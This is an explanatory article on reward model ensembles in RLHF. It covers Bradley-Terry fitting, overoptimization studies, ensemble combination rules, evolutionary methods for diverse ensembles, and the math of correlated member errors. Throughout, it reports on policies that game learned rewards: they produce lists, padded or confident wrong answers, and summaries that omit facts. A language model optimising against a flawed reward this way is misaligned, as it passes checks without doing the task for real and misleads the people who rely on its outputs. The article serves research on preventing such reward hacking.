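# Lexicase selection, novelty search and MAP-Elites as ways to build reward model ensembles

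## Reward models, ensembles and evolutionary search

A reward model is a learned function that takes an output of an AI system, such as a chatbot's answer, and returns a number estimating how much people would prefer it. Developers use reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive. People compare some outputs, a model learns to predict their choices, and the model can then score outputs that nobody has time to read. The main use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce outputs that score well.

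Every reward model makes mistakes, and training a system to score well tends to produce outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly. A common defence is an ensemble, a set of reward models whose scores developers combine or compare in the hope that one member catches what another misses. But the members usually start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same preferences by gradient descent (small repeated adjustments that lower the average error). Often they differ only in their random seed, and they tend to make mistakes on the same outputs. Lexicase selection, novelty search and MAP-Elites are three methods from evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that searches for solutions by imitating natural selection. All three tend to keep a collection of candidates varied. Whether they would make better ensembles depends partly on how preferences are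 turned into scores.

### How preferences become a score

A preference is one recorded judgement that output A is better than output B for a given prompt. The standard way to turn many of them into a score is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every output y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of a person's choice:

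P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the function r that makes the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising

loss(r) = − Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

over all recorded pairs, where y⁺ is the output the annotator chose and y⁻ is the other one. In practice r is a language model whose last layer returns a single number. Because the loss is a sum, a function can do badly on a few preferences and make up for it on the rest.

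The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt does not change the result. This is harmless for a single model, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the minimum or median across an ensemble is meaningless if each member has its own constant. They add a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

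The formula also assumes that people's choices fit a set of scores, which may not be true. If most annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores reproduces their choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that the best fit is then the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real choice frequencies, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it.

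### Steering a system with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n. The language model (the policy, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) writes n outputs to a prompt, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, usually with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the new policy and π₀ the starting one. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the new policy's outputs, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift from π₀. Under the best policy for this objective, an output's probability is proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses this form in its analysis. If one output scores 2 points higher than another, its odds against the other are multiplied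 by about 7 when β = 1 and by about 55 when β = 0.5. Two reward models that rank every pair of outputs the same way can therefore lead to different policies if the gaps between their scores differ, whereas best-of-n depends only on the ranking.

Best-of-n also drifts from the starting model. The usual formula for its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Eisenstein and colleagues treat these values as upper bounds.

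Optimisation acts directly on the learned score and only indirectly on what people want. Overoptimization occurs when raising the learned reward further lowers the true quality of outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect and tied it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that the learned score typically keeps rising, while the true reward rises for a time and then often falls. The reward model learned from a fixed set of outputs, and optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that the set did not cover.

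The KL penalty slows this movement but, as Eisenstein and colleagues note, does not correct the reward model's errors. It also holds the policy back where moving away from the starting model would be a real improvement.

More preferences help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much drift a given stock of comparisons can support. In their model the true rewards of possible outputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and no policy can gain more than roughly

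s · √(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

where K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. The authors then let a 70-billion-parameter reward model stand in for the annotators (a gold reward, in the field's term), and the predicted shape explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results.

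### Three hypotheses that fit the same data

Overoptimization is possible because a finite set of preferences fits many reward functions. In an invented example, annotators have compared pairs of answers to a few dozen factual questions, and in every pair the answer they chose happened to be correct, long and confident in tone, while its rival was wrong, short and hesitant. Three reward hypotheses, meaning candidate reward functions that fit the preference data to some degree, each give 2 points to an answer with a particular feature and 0 to an answer without it. The first rewards correctness, the second length and the third a confident tone. On every recorded pair, each hypothesis scores the chosen answer 2 points above its rival, assigns 88% probability to the annotator's choice and incurs a loss of 0.127, so the data don't favour any of them. The policy then writes four answers to a new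 question.

| New answer | Correctness | Length | Confident tone | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short, hesitant | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Wrong, long, hesitant | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Wrong, short, confident | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Wrong, long, confident | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |

Best-of-four picks the right answer under the correctness hypothesis and a wrong one under either of the others. Averaging the three scores also picks a wrong answer, the long and confident one, because two members make the same mistake on it. So averaging can fail even when an ensemble's members disagree, but someone who looked at the separate columns would at least have a reason to check that answer.

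Real reward models have trouble with these same features. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the top model in a public ranking. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with a hedge, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the hedge came before the right answer. An older model scored long answers higher, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against that bias, gave long correct answers lower scores.

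Lamparth and colleagues then showed that penalising one feature can shift optimisation to another. They trained a small language model against one of these reward models and subtracted a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got more open-ended factual questions wrong, while its multiple-choice accuracy stayed about the same. The penalty caused these changes, since neither confidence nor accuracy changed without it.

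A good score on held-out preferences (ones kept back from training) also doesn't show which hypothesis a model has learned. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks and three model sizes, varying only the random seeds. Each set of 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. The largest summarisation models, for example, averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8. But two models with different pretraining seeds chose different outputs as the best of 16 more than half the time on both summarisation and dialogue.

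In the invented case, one more preference, for a short correct answer over a long wrong one, would be strong evidence against the length hypothesis. But Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit equally well even with unlimited data. They add that this ambiguity is harmless when every function that fits leads to the same outcome in the intended use. For a single model, that is true of the constant that Bradley-Terry leaves open for each prompt, but not of the choice between rewarding correctness and rewarding length, which can favour different answers.

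### Evolutionary search and the choice of parents

An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly updates a population of candidate solutions. In each round, it evaluates the candidates, selects some as parents and copies them with random changes (variation) to form the next population. For reward models, each candidate is one reward hypothesis. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024), for example, varies its candidates by adding random noise. The process needs no gradient and produces many candidates rather than the single one that ordinary training produces.

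The selection rule largely determines whether those candidates still differ at the end. Suppose there are ten recorded preferences, and candidates A and B rank the same eight correctly. Candidate C ranks only four correctly, but two of those are the ones that A and B both miss. Selection on the average score favours A and B, so C soon disappears, leaving no candidate that ranks those two preferences correctly. Lexicase selection instead filters the candidates on one preference at a time, in random order. All three candidates rank two of the ten preferences correctly, and C alone is correct on two of the other eight, so C becomes the parent in a quarter of all draws.

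Spector, Ding and Boldi (2023), in *Particularity*, generalise this contrast into the design principle that each challenge, and each combination of challenges, should be considered on its own rather than averaged with the others. A candidate like C is a specialist, very good on some cases and bad on others. Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2019), in *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*, observe that methods that select on total error pick specialists much less often than lexicase selection does. Gradient descent on the summed Bradley-Terry loss also favours models that do well on average.

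Novelty search rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones, regardless of its success. MAP-Elites uses both behaviour and success, keeping the best candidate found in each cell of a grid of behaviours. It is a form of quality-diversity search, which *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020) describes as returning a large collection of good solutions that differ in features the user has chosen.

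Lexicase selection protects differences that show up in the recorded cases, but the correctness, length and tone hypotheses all pass every recorded preference, so it cannot tell them apart. It picks a parent among them at random, and over many generations chance can eliminate two of the three. A MAP-Elites grid with an axis measuring how closely a candidate's scores follow length could put the length and correctness hypotheses in separate cells, but only if someone had thought of length beforehand.

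### Two reasons to keep several hypotheses

Developers might keep several reward hypotheses for either of two reasons, and each requires a different collection. People may want different things, so no single reward function is right for all of them. Or there may be one true standard, such as whether an answer is correct, and the developers are unsure which hypothesis captures it.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats differences in what people want as a form of hidden context, meaning information that affects a preference but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the annotator was. Its example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of the chatbot's users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training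 on all users' pooled preferences teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts poorer students badly.

The example follows from a theorem that, with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an output wins against the alternatives. The ranking does not depend on how much each user gains or loses. If 80% of users gain 1 unit from leaving the grant out and 20% lose 10, the average user is worse off by 1.2 units, but leaving it out still wins 80% of the comparisons.

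A reward model that gives each response a single score cannot distinguish two equal groups with opposite preferences from a population that hardly cares, because in both cases the two responses get similar scores. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues more broadly that a reward model trained on pooled preferences cannot distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split. That claim is too strong as stated, because under Bradley-Terry unanimity drives the two scores apart and an even split pulls them together.

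Much of the work on uncertainty in reward models, including *RewardUQ* (2026), assumes that preferences come from one deterministic reward function and that all the randomness lies in the labels. Any uncertainty about the reward is then epistemic, meaning it comes from ignorance that more data can reduce, rather than aleatoric, meaning it comes from variation that more labels cannot remove.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separated ignorance from inherent spread in a test where the truth was known exactly. A language model predicted the rolls of 500 biased three-sided dice from written descriptions, and a small statistical model updated the predictions as real rolls came in. Estimated ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the estimate of the dice's own spread stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892. Although annotators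 are much less tidy than dice, more labels will likewise show developers more exactly how a population divides without reducing the disagreement itself.

Researchers can interpret the same disagreement among annotators as error or as a sign of different preferences. Coste and colleagues report that annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time. They imitate this in their experiments by flipping a quarter of the labels at random, which treats disagreement as error to be averaged out. For Siththaranjan and colleagues, disagreement may be the only evidence of a group whose preferences the pooled score would ignore.

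Evidence that a method serves one purpose therefore does not necessarily show that it serves the other. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues give the example of a robotic assistant that hands people objects, where left-handed and right-handed people may prefer different sides. A collection with one reward function for each group represents both groups, but both functions could still wrongly reward fast, jerky movements, for example. Conversely, a developer who is unsure whether annotators were responding to correctness, length or tone has good reason to keep all three hypotheses, even if no group of users wants long answers for their own sake.

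For the second purpose, an ensemble needs members that fit the data but fail in different places. The members' scores alone cannot show which methods produce such members. Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that an error shared by all members cannot be distinguished from a real difference in quality using only those scores. Testing any of these methods therefore requires an outside measure of output quality or further assumptions about how the errors arise.

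## Reward model ensembles trained by gradient descent

The ensembles that take the least compute to train consist of copies of one pretrained language model that differ only in their random seed. The seed sets the order of the training data and the starting weights of the score head, the new last layer that outputs the score. Coste and colleagues built their ensembles this way and trained every member on all the preference data, because members trained on less tend to be worse.

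Eisenstein and colleagues call such a set a finetune ensemble. They compare it with a pretrain ensemble, whose members come from separate pretraining runs. In a pretrain ensemble, the seed also determines the starting weights of the whole network and which part of a large text collection it learns from. Pretraining takes much more compute than finetuning, so the members of most ensembles differ only in their finetuning seeds.

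### Combining the scores

A developer also needs a rule that turns k scores into one. The three main rules are

mean(x, y) = (1/k) Σ rᵢ(x, y)

minimum(x, y) = minᵢ rᵢ(x, y)

penalised mean(x, y) = mean(x, y) − λ · (1/k) Σ (rᵢ(x, y) − mean(x, y))²

The last one subtracts the variance of the members' scores from their mean, and λ sets how strongly it penalises disagreement. Coste and colleagues call optimising the minimum "worst-case optimization" and optimising the penalised mean "uncertainty-weighted optimization". Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation instead of the variance and also try the median.

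In this invented case, five members score three answers and λ is 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, all members score it correctly | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Poor, one member overrates it | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Poor, all members overrate it | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

One large error raises the second answer's mean score above the good answer's. The minimum and the penalised mean both correct this. Neither helps with the third answer, because all five models make the same error and there is no disagreement to penalise.

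The conservative rules can also fail when the members disagree. In the earlier example of three hypotheses that reward correctness, length and a confident tone, the minimum is 0 for all four new answers, so it does not distinguish between them. The variance is 0.89 for all four, so the penalised mean ranks them in the same order as the plain mean and still puts the long, confident, wrong answer first.

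### Overoptimization of a single reward model

The standard experiment for testing such rules comes from Gao and colleagues, who studied single reward models in 2022. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs with it and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and scored the results with the gold reward, which was the true standard because it had produced the labels.

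Two short formulas fitted the results. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score changed by

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficient a sets the early rise in the gold score, and b sets the later decline. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

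Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so they tolerated more optimisation. More data also helped, but models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the effect of data quantity, a gap that Aouad and colleagues later addressed. Larger policies started with higher gold scores but overoptimised by about the same amount. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL figures for the two methods are not comparable.

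At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with the KL penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold reward mainly to outputs unlike the training data, where a pattern the reward model has learned stops holding. For example, a model that has learned to score longer answers higher goes on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They reason that independent noise in the reward model's score would slow progress but never turn it into a loss. If the score is the gold score plus such noise, and both are normally distributed with variances V and N, each extra point of learned reward brings V/(V + N) points of gold reward on average, or half a point when the variances are equal.

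Averaging several models should reduce independent noise. Whether it also prevents the decline depends on whether the models make the same errors on unfamiliar outputs. Gao and colleagues did not test ensembles, but they named substantial correlation between reward models as a reason results with a gold reward might not carry over to real use.

### Five models and random label noise

Coste and colleagues ran this experiment with ensembles in 2023. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and their policy had 1.4 billion. Each ensemble had five members, which had 44 million parameters each in most experiments. They trained one set of ensembles on the gold reward model's labels and another on the same labels with a quarter of them flipped.

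They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4. With clean labels, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average of the five members used individually. With flipped labels, the gain was up to about 75%. Optimizing the plain mean still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, while optimizing the minimum or the penalised mean did not. All five members trained on the same flipped labels, so the gain must have come from differences in how their seeds led them to fit those labels.

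The percentages refer to average scores and overstate the improvement on a typical prompt. With 44-million-parameter members and noisy labels, the ensembles' answers beat a single model's on about 58% of prompts. With 1.3-billion-parameter members, they did so on 72 to 74%.

The ensembles were less effective in reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced overoptimization but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed the rest without visibly reducing performance. With a single reward model, removing overoptimization took a weight of 0.2 and led to a clearly lower gold score. In a longer run of 10,000 steps, the ensembles with the small penalty stayed close to their best result. Adding a fourth member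 to the ensemble improved results noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little.

The variance penalty seems to have worked by discouraging the policy from producing outputs that only some members overrated. When the policy maximised the plain mean on noisy labels, the variance among members grew to about 2.5 times its starting value. Under the penalised mean, it grew by about 20%.

The sample answers are more mixed. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was "a major hub for a variety of airlines". The policy trained on the penalised mean gave a shorter and more varied answer, but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, although it is about 14 miles south. A small policy may not have learned the right distance, but the ensemble's reward evidently did not prevent it from confidently stating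 a wrong one.

### Separate pretraining

Coste and colleagues also noticed that a reward model's loss on held-out preferences did not predict whether it would be overoptimised. The member with the highest loss was not overoptimised, while some with lower losses were. Eisenstein and colleagues centred their study on this problem, which they call underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it produces models that perform equally well on data like that used in training but differently on other data.

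Eisenstein et al. (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), differing only in seed, and fine-tuned each five times. Two of their three tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between replies from a helpful assistant. The third used models trained to judge whether a summary of a news article agrees with the article.

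The 25 models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but they scored the outputs selected by best-of-n differently. When one of the largest summarisation models picked the best of 64 summaries, its own average score for the chosen summaries rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Models with the same pretraining seed but a different fine-tuning seed gave the same summaries 2.63, and models with a different pretraining seed gave them 2.35. So 89% of the apparent gain was real when judged by a model with the same pretraining seed, and 76% when judged by one with a different pretraining seed. The latter figure was 80% for the smallest models, so larger reward models did not close the gap. Two models chose the same summary 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% of the time if they did not.

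Ensembles with different pretraining seeds also gave better results. Eisenstein and colleagues judged the outputs with a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences. When a single 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, its pick beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time. A finetune ensemble of five raised this to 87.3% and a pretrain ensemble to 90.0%. For the assistant task, with 32 candidates, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

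Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point, and overoptimization appeared. The table gives the judge's average score for summaries after training with each of two weights on the KL penalty. The lower weight lets the policy move further. Both ensembles use the mean of their members' rewards.

| Size of reward models | KL penalty weight | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
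|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, more drift made the summaries worse in every case, but least with the pretrain ensemble. At the middle size, more drift still improved the summaries only with the pretrain ensemble. At the largest size, both ensembles did much better than the single model and about as well as each other. So pretraining diversity helped most when the reward models were weak.

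Combining scores by mean, median, minimum or penalised mean made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. For the largest pretrain ensemble, best-of-64 summaries won 90.0% of comparisons under the mean and 88.3% under the minimum. The conservative rules did slightly better only with the smallest summarisation models.

### Errors that the ensembles did not correct

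Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at how the outputs had changed, using the 770-million-parameter reward models. In the preference data, about 8% of assistant replies contained lists, both among those annotators preferred and among those they rejected. After reinforcement learning, lists appeared in roughly half the replies from three of the five policies trained on single members, and in roughly half the replies from the policy trained on the ensemble's mean reward.

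Under the ensemble, summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the original post. Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries and ones that copied more, but optimisation pushed both length and copying far beyond anything in the data. On the news task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Summaries with fewer claims have fewer chances to contradict the article, and every ensemble member rewarded them for it. Ensembles therefore brought only small gains on that task, and using different pretraining seeds hardly helped.

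The proposed explanation is geometric. Ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary between outputs they score as good and those they score as bad. Optimisation moves the policy away from that boundary into regions where none of the members has training data. They may all extrapolate the same trend there, in which case the variance is low even though the scores are wrong.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

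Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative ensembles "practically" eliminate overoptimization under best-of-n, and do the same under PPO with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles only reduce it, even when each member is pretrained from a different seed. The choice of seeds cannot explain this disagreement, because Coste and colleagues varied only the seeds used after pretraining. Their ensembles were therefore less diverse and would be expected to reduce overoptimization less.

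The labels are a more likely reason. Flipping a quarter of them at random creates errors with no pattern, which different seeds fit differently, and combining models works best when they differ in this way. Human annotators make systematic errors, such as mildly preferring longer responses, and every ensemble member can learn them. Gao and colleagues had already pointed out that a gold reward leaves out any mismatch between what annotators choose and what people want.

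The studies also judged success differently. Afrin and Shihab distinguish overoptimization from reward hacking, a broader term for any behaviour that earns reward in a way the developer would not endorse. Coste and colleagues measured only the gold score, so if their gold reward gave long answers higher scores, longer answers would have counted as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues inspected the outputs, so they could report that lists became more common regardless of the judge's scores. They also used a second judge, a general language model that had not seen the preference data. Under reinforcement learning, its scores showed more hacking than those of the judge trained on the same preferences as the ensembles, which suggests that a judge can share the errors it is meant to detect.

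The training runs also differed. Coste and colleagues measured KL divergence and reward throughout a single run, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each penalty weight. Partway through a run, a policy may not yet have exploited the reward model as much as its KL divergence allows. This is less likely to be the main reason the results differ, because Coste and colleagues saw no late decline in their 10,000-step run.

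The two sets of results are compatible. Combining members removes errors that differ between them, many of which come from random label noise, but it leaves the errors that come from a pattern in human judgements.

### Merging the members into one model

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computation per score as a single model. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by fine-tuning several reward models and averaging their weights into a single model. Averaging works because fine-tuned models that share their pretraining stay linearly connected, meaning that networks on the straight line between their weights also perform well. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model. Ramé and colleagues report that, on summarisation tasks, a policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against one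 trained with a single reward model.

The method therefore depends on shared pretraining, which limited diversity in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. It also loses the members' separate scores, so nobody can check afterwards where they disagreed.

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) creates the variety inside one network. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer has a feed-forward part that processes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Fu and Xue copy this part eight times to make eight "experts", called a mixture of experts. One expert handles every token and has a fixed weight of 0.75. For each token, a small router also picks two, four or six of the other seven, which share the remaining 0.25. After training on preferences, Fu and Xue average the experts back into one ordinary network, using 1,000 preference pairs to set the weights of the seven routed experts.

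The merged model scored outputs as fast as a single reward model, while a four-member ensemble took 4.04 times as long. Training the merged model took about two hours, compared with one for the single model and four for the ensemble. In PPO runs with 1.1-billion-parameter reward models, merged models trained with four or six routed experts generally reached higher gold scores than WARM and four-member ensembles under any of the three rules.

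The lead over ensembles is narrow, however. With GPT-4.1 nano as judge, the six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons with the mean ensemble and lost 17.6%, with the rest tied. The four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The gold score still declined after its peak. The baseline was also weak, since the single reward model picked the answer people preferred in only 44.6% of pairs from a helpfulness dataset, below the 50% expected by chance. The gold reward model was trained on the same preferences as the models it evaluated, so it may have missed errors they all learned from those data.

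### Tests since 2025

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, compared their own method with four-member ensembles. They used a gold reward, as Coste and colleagues had, but a larger policy (7 billion parameters) and reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion. The policy still overoptimized with both the minimum and the penalised mean. They tested the KL penalty as a separate method, so the ensembles probably ran without one. If so, the result agrees with Coste and colleagues, who found that ensembles alone were not enough to prevent overoptimization under PPO.

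Dai and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a reward model loses on unfamiliar outputs. They trained a model to predict which tokens could follow at each point in the reward model's training data, and called an output supported if it contained only such tokens. On pairs of supported outputs, the reward model agreed with the gold reward 75.91% of the time, about as often as on its test set. On unsupported ones it agreed 58.10% of the time, not far above chance. The policy produced more unsupported outputs as training went on. Dai and colleagues' method penalises the policy for choosing unsupported tokens, so it does not depend on disagreement between ensemble members.

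*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used a more varied ensemble, but this did not solve the problem. Its evaluators were four language models from different developers, so they differed in far more than their random seeds. Each read a solution to a maths problem, and the reward was the average logarithm of the probabilities they gave to the answer "Yes". With this average, one low probability lowers the reward a lot. If three evaluators give 90% and one gives 1%, the reward is the same as if all four gave 29%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers, rose at first and then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

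GSM8K has known answers, so measuring this decline did not require another model's judgement. But the evaluators were general language models instead of reward models trained on preferences, and one of the four was the model being trained, whose standards may have shifted as its weights changed. The result shows that using evaluators from different developers and pretraining runs is not sufficient protection, though the four may not all have made the same errors.

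Evidence from public reward models suggests that some weaknesses vary by developer. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on pairs of answers. The worse answer in each pair had the same length and structure as the better one but contained a single flaw from a list of 13 types. When the flaw was one type of false or unsupported authority, a 0.6-billion-parameter model preferred the better answer in 34% of pairs, and a 1.8-billion-parameter model from another developer did so in 94%. When the flaw was a lack of proper caveats, no model preferred the better answer in more than 77% of pairs, and one did so in only 21%. An ensemble of such models might correct the false-authority errors but would probably still have trouble with missing caveats. Liu and colleagues did not combine the models, and their averages do not show whether the models failed on the same pairs.

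### What the members keep in common

Members of a gradient ensemble still score some outputs differently. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty, and was lowest between models with different pretraining seeds. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes the same process in terms of the policy. A policy that maximises the mean score soon finds outputs that only some members overrate, and these can be detected by the spread of their scores.

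Ensemble members make much the same errors on particular features. Some of these errors come from the preference data. Annotators slightly favoured long summaries and ones that copied text, and every member learned from the same choices, so changing the seed does not remove the pattern. Other shared errors seem to come from pretraining. The preference data did not favour lists, yet models from separate pretraining runs rewarded them. Those runs used the same architecture and drew their text from the same collection, so a new seed changed less than it might seem. In 2022, Gleave and Irving already suspected that shared pretraining was why disagreement within an ensemble did not help them choose which outputs to label.

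Adding more members of the same kind does not help with such errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves this for the limit of a large ensemble. It shows that the gold reward of a policy trained on n members approaches the best possible value at a rate of 1/√n if the members' errors average out to zero. If the members share a bias, the policy still converges, but to the one that is best for the biased average.

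## How shared errors limit an ensemble

How much averaging helps depends on how large the members' errors are and how strongly they move together. Suppose J reward models score the possible outputs for one prompt, and member j's score for an output is

score = q + bⱼ + eⱼ

Here q is the output's true quality, bⱼ is a constant for that member and prompt, and eⱼ is an error that varies between outputs. The constant does not affect the ranking. Over the outputs the policy might write, each member's errors have mean zero and variance s². Let r now be the average correlation between two members' errors.

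### The variance of the average error

The variance of a sum of J errors is made up of J variances, each equal to s², and J(J − 1) covariances, which average r·s². Dividing the sum by J divides its variance by J², so

variance of the mean error = (J·s² + J(J − 1)·r·s²) / J² = s² · (1/J + r(J − 1)/J)

This equals s²/J if the errors are uncorrelated and s² if they are identical, in which case extra members don't reduce it. The formula can be rewritten as r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/J, so adding members shrinks the second term but not the first.

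Independent members with the same variance would need to number

J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

to average out error equally well. This is the effective number of members, and for any positive r it stays below 1/r. At r = 0.6 the ceiling is 1.67, and five members already provide 1.47. At r = 0.2 the ceiling is 5, and five members provide 2.78.

Long before reward models, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number tends to be very low.

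Language models' errors are correlated strongly enough for the ceiling to matter. On maths and science questions, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between models of different families. These correlations put the ceilings at about 1.5, 1.9 and 2.1 independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones.

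A new random seed changes little here too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) trained two language-model judges that differed only in their seed. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second seed raised the panel's effective number of judges by only 0.11. These judges were prompted to choose between answers, so the figures may differ for reward models with a score head.

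### When diversity costs accuracy

A method that makes members more varied may also make each one worse. The table compares three hypothetical ensembles of five reward models. Disagreement is the expected variance of the five scores around their mean, assuming the members share the same constant for the prompt.

| Ensemble | Member variance s² | Correlation r | Variance of mean error | Disagreement |
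|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar members | 1 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Diverse and equally accurate | 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Diverse but less accurate | 2 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 1.28 |

Lowering the correlation from 0.6 to 0.2 nearly halves the variance of the mean error if the members stay as accurate as before. If their own error variance doubles, the ensemble ends up slightly worse than the similar one, so the diversity has not paid. The two effects cancel when

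s² · 0.36 = 0.68, or s² ≈ 1.9

Diverse members can therefore have about 1.9 times the error variance of similar ones, or typical errors about 37% larger, before the advantage disappears. In general, the break-even ratio is (1 + (J − 1)r₁) / (1 + (J − 1)r₂), where r₁ is the correlation in the similar ensemble and r₂ the correlation in the diverse one. For these two correlations, the ratio is 1.33 with two members and approaches 3 as the ensemble grows. Diverse members can be less accurate in a larger ensemble because averaging removes more of their separate errors.

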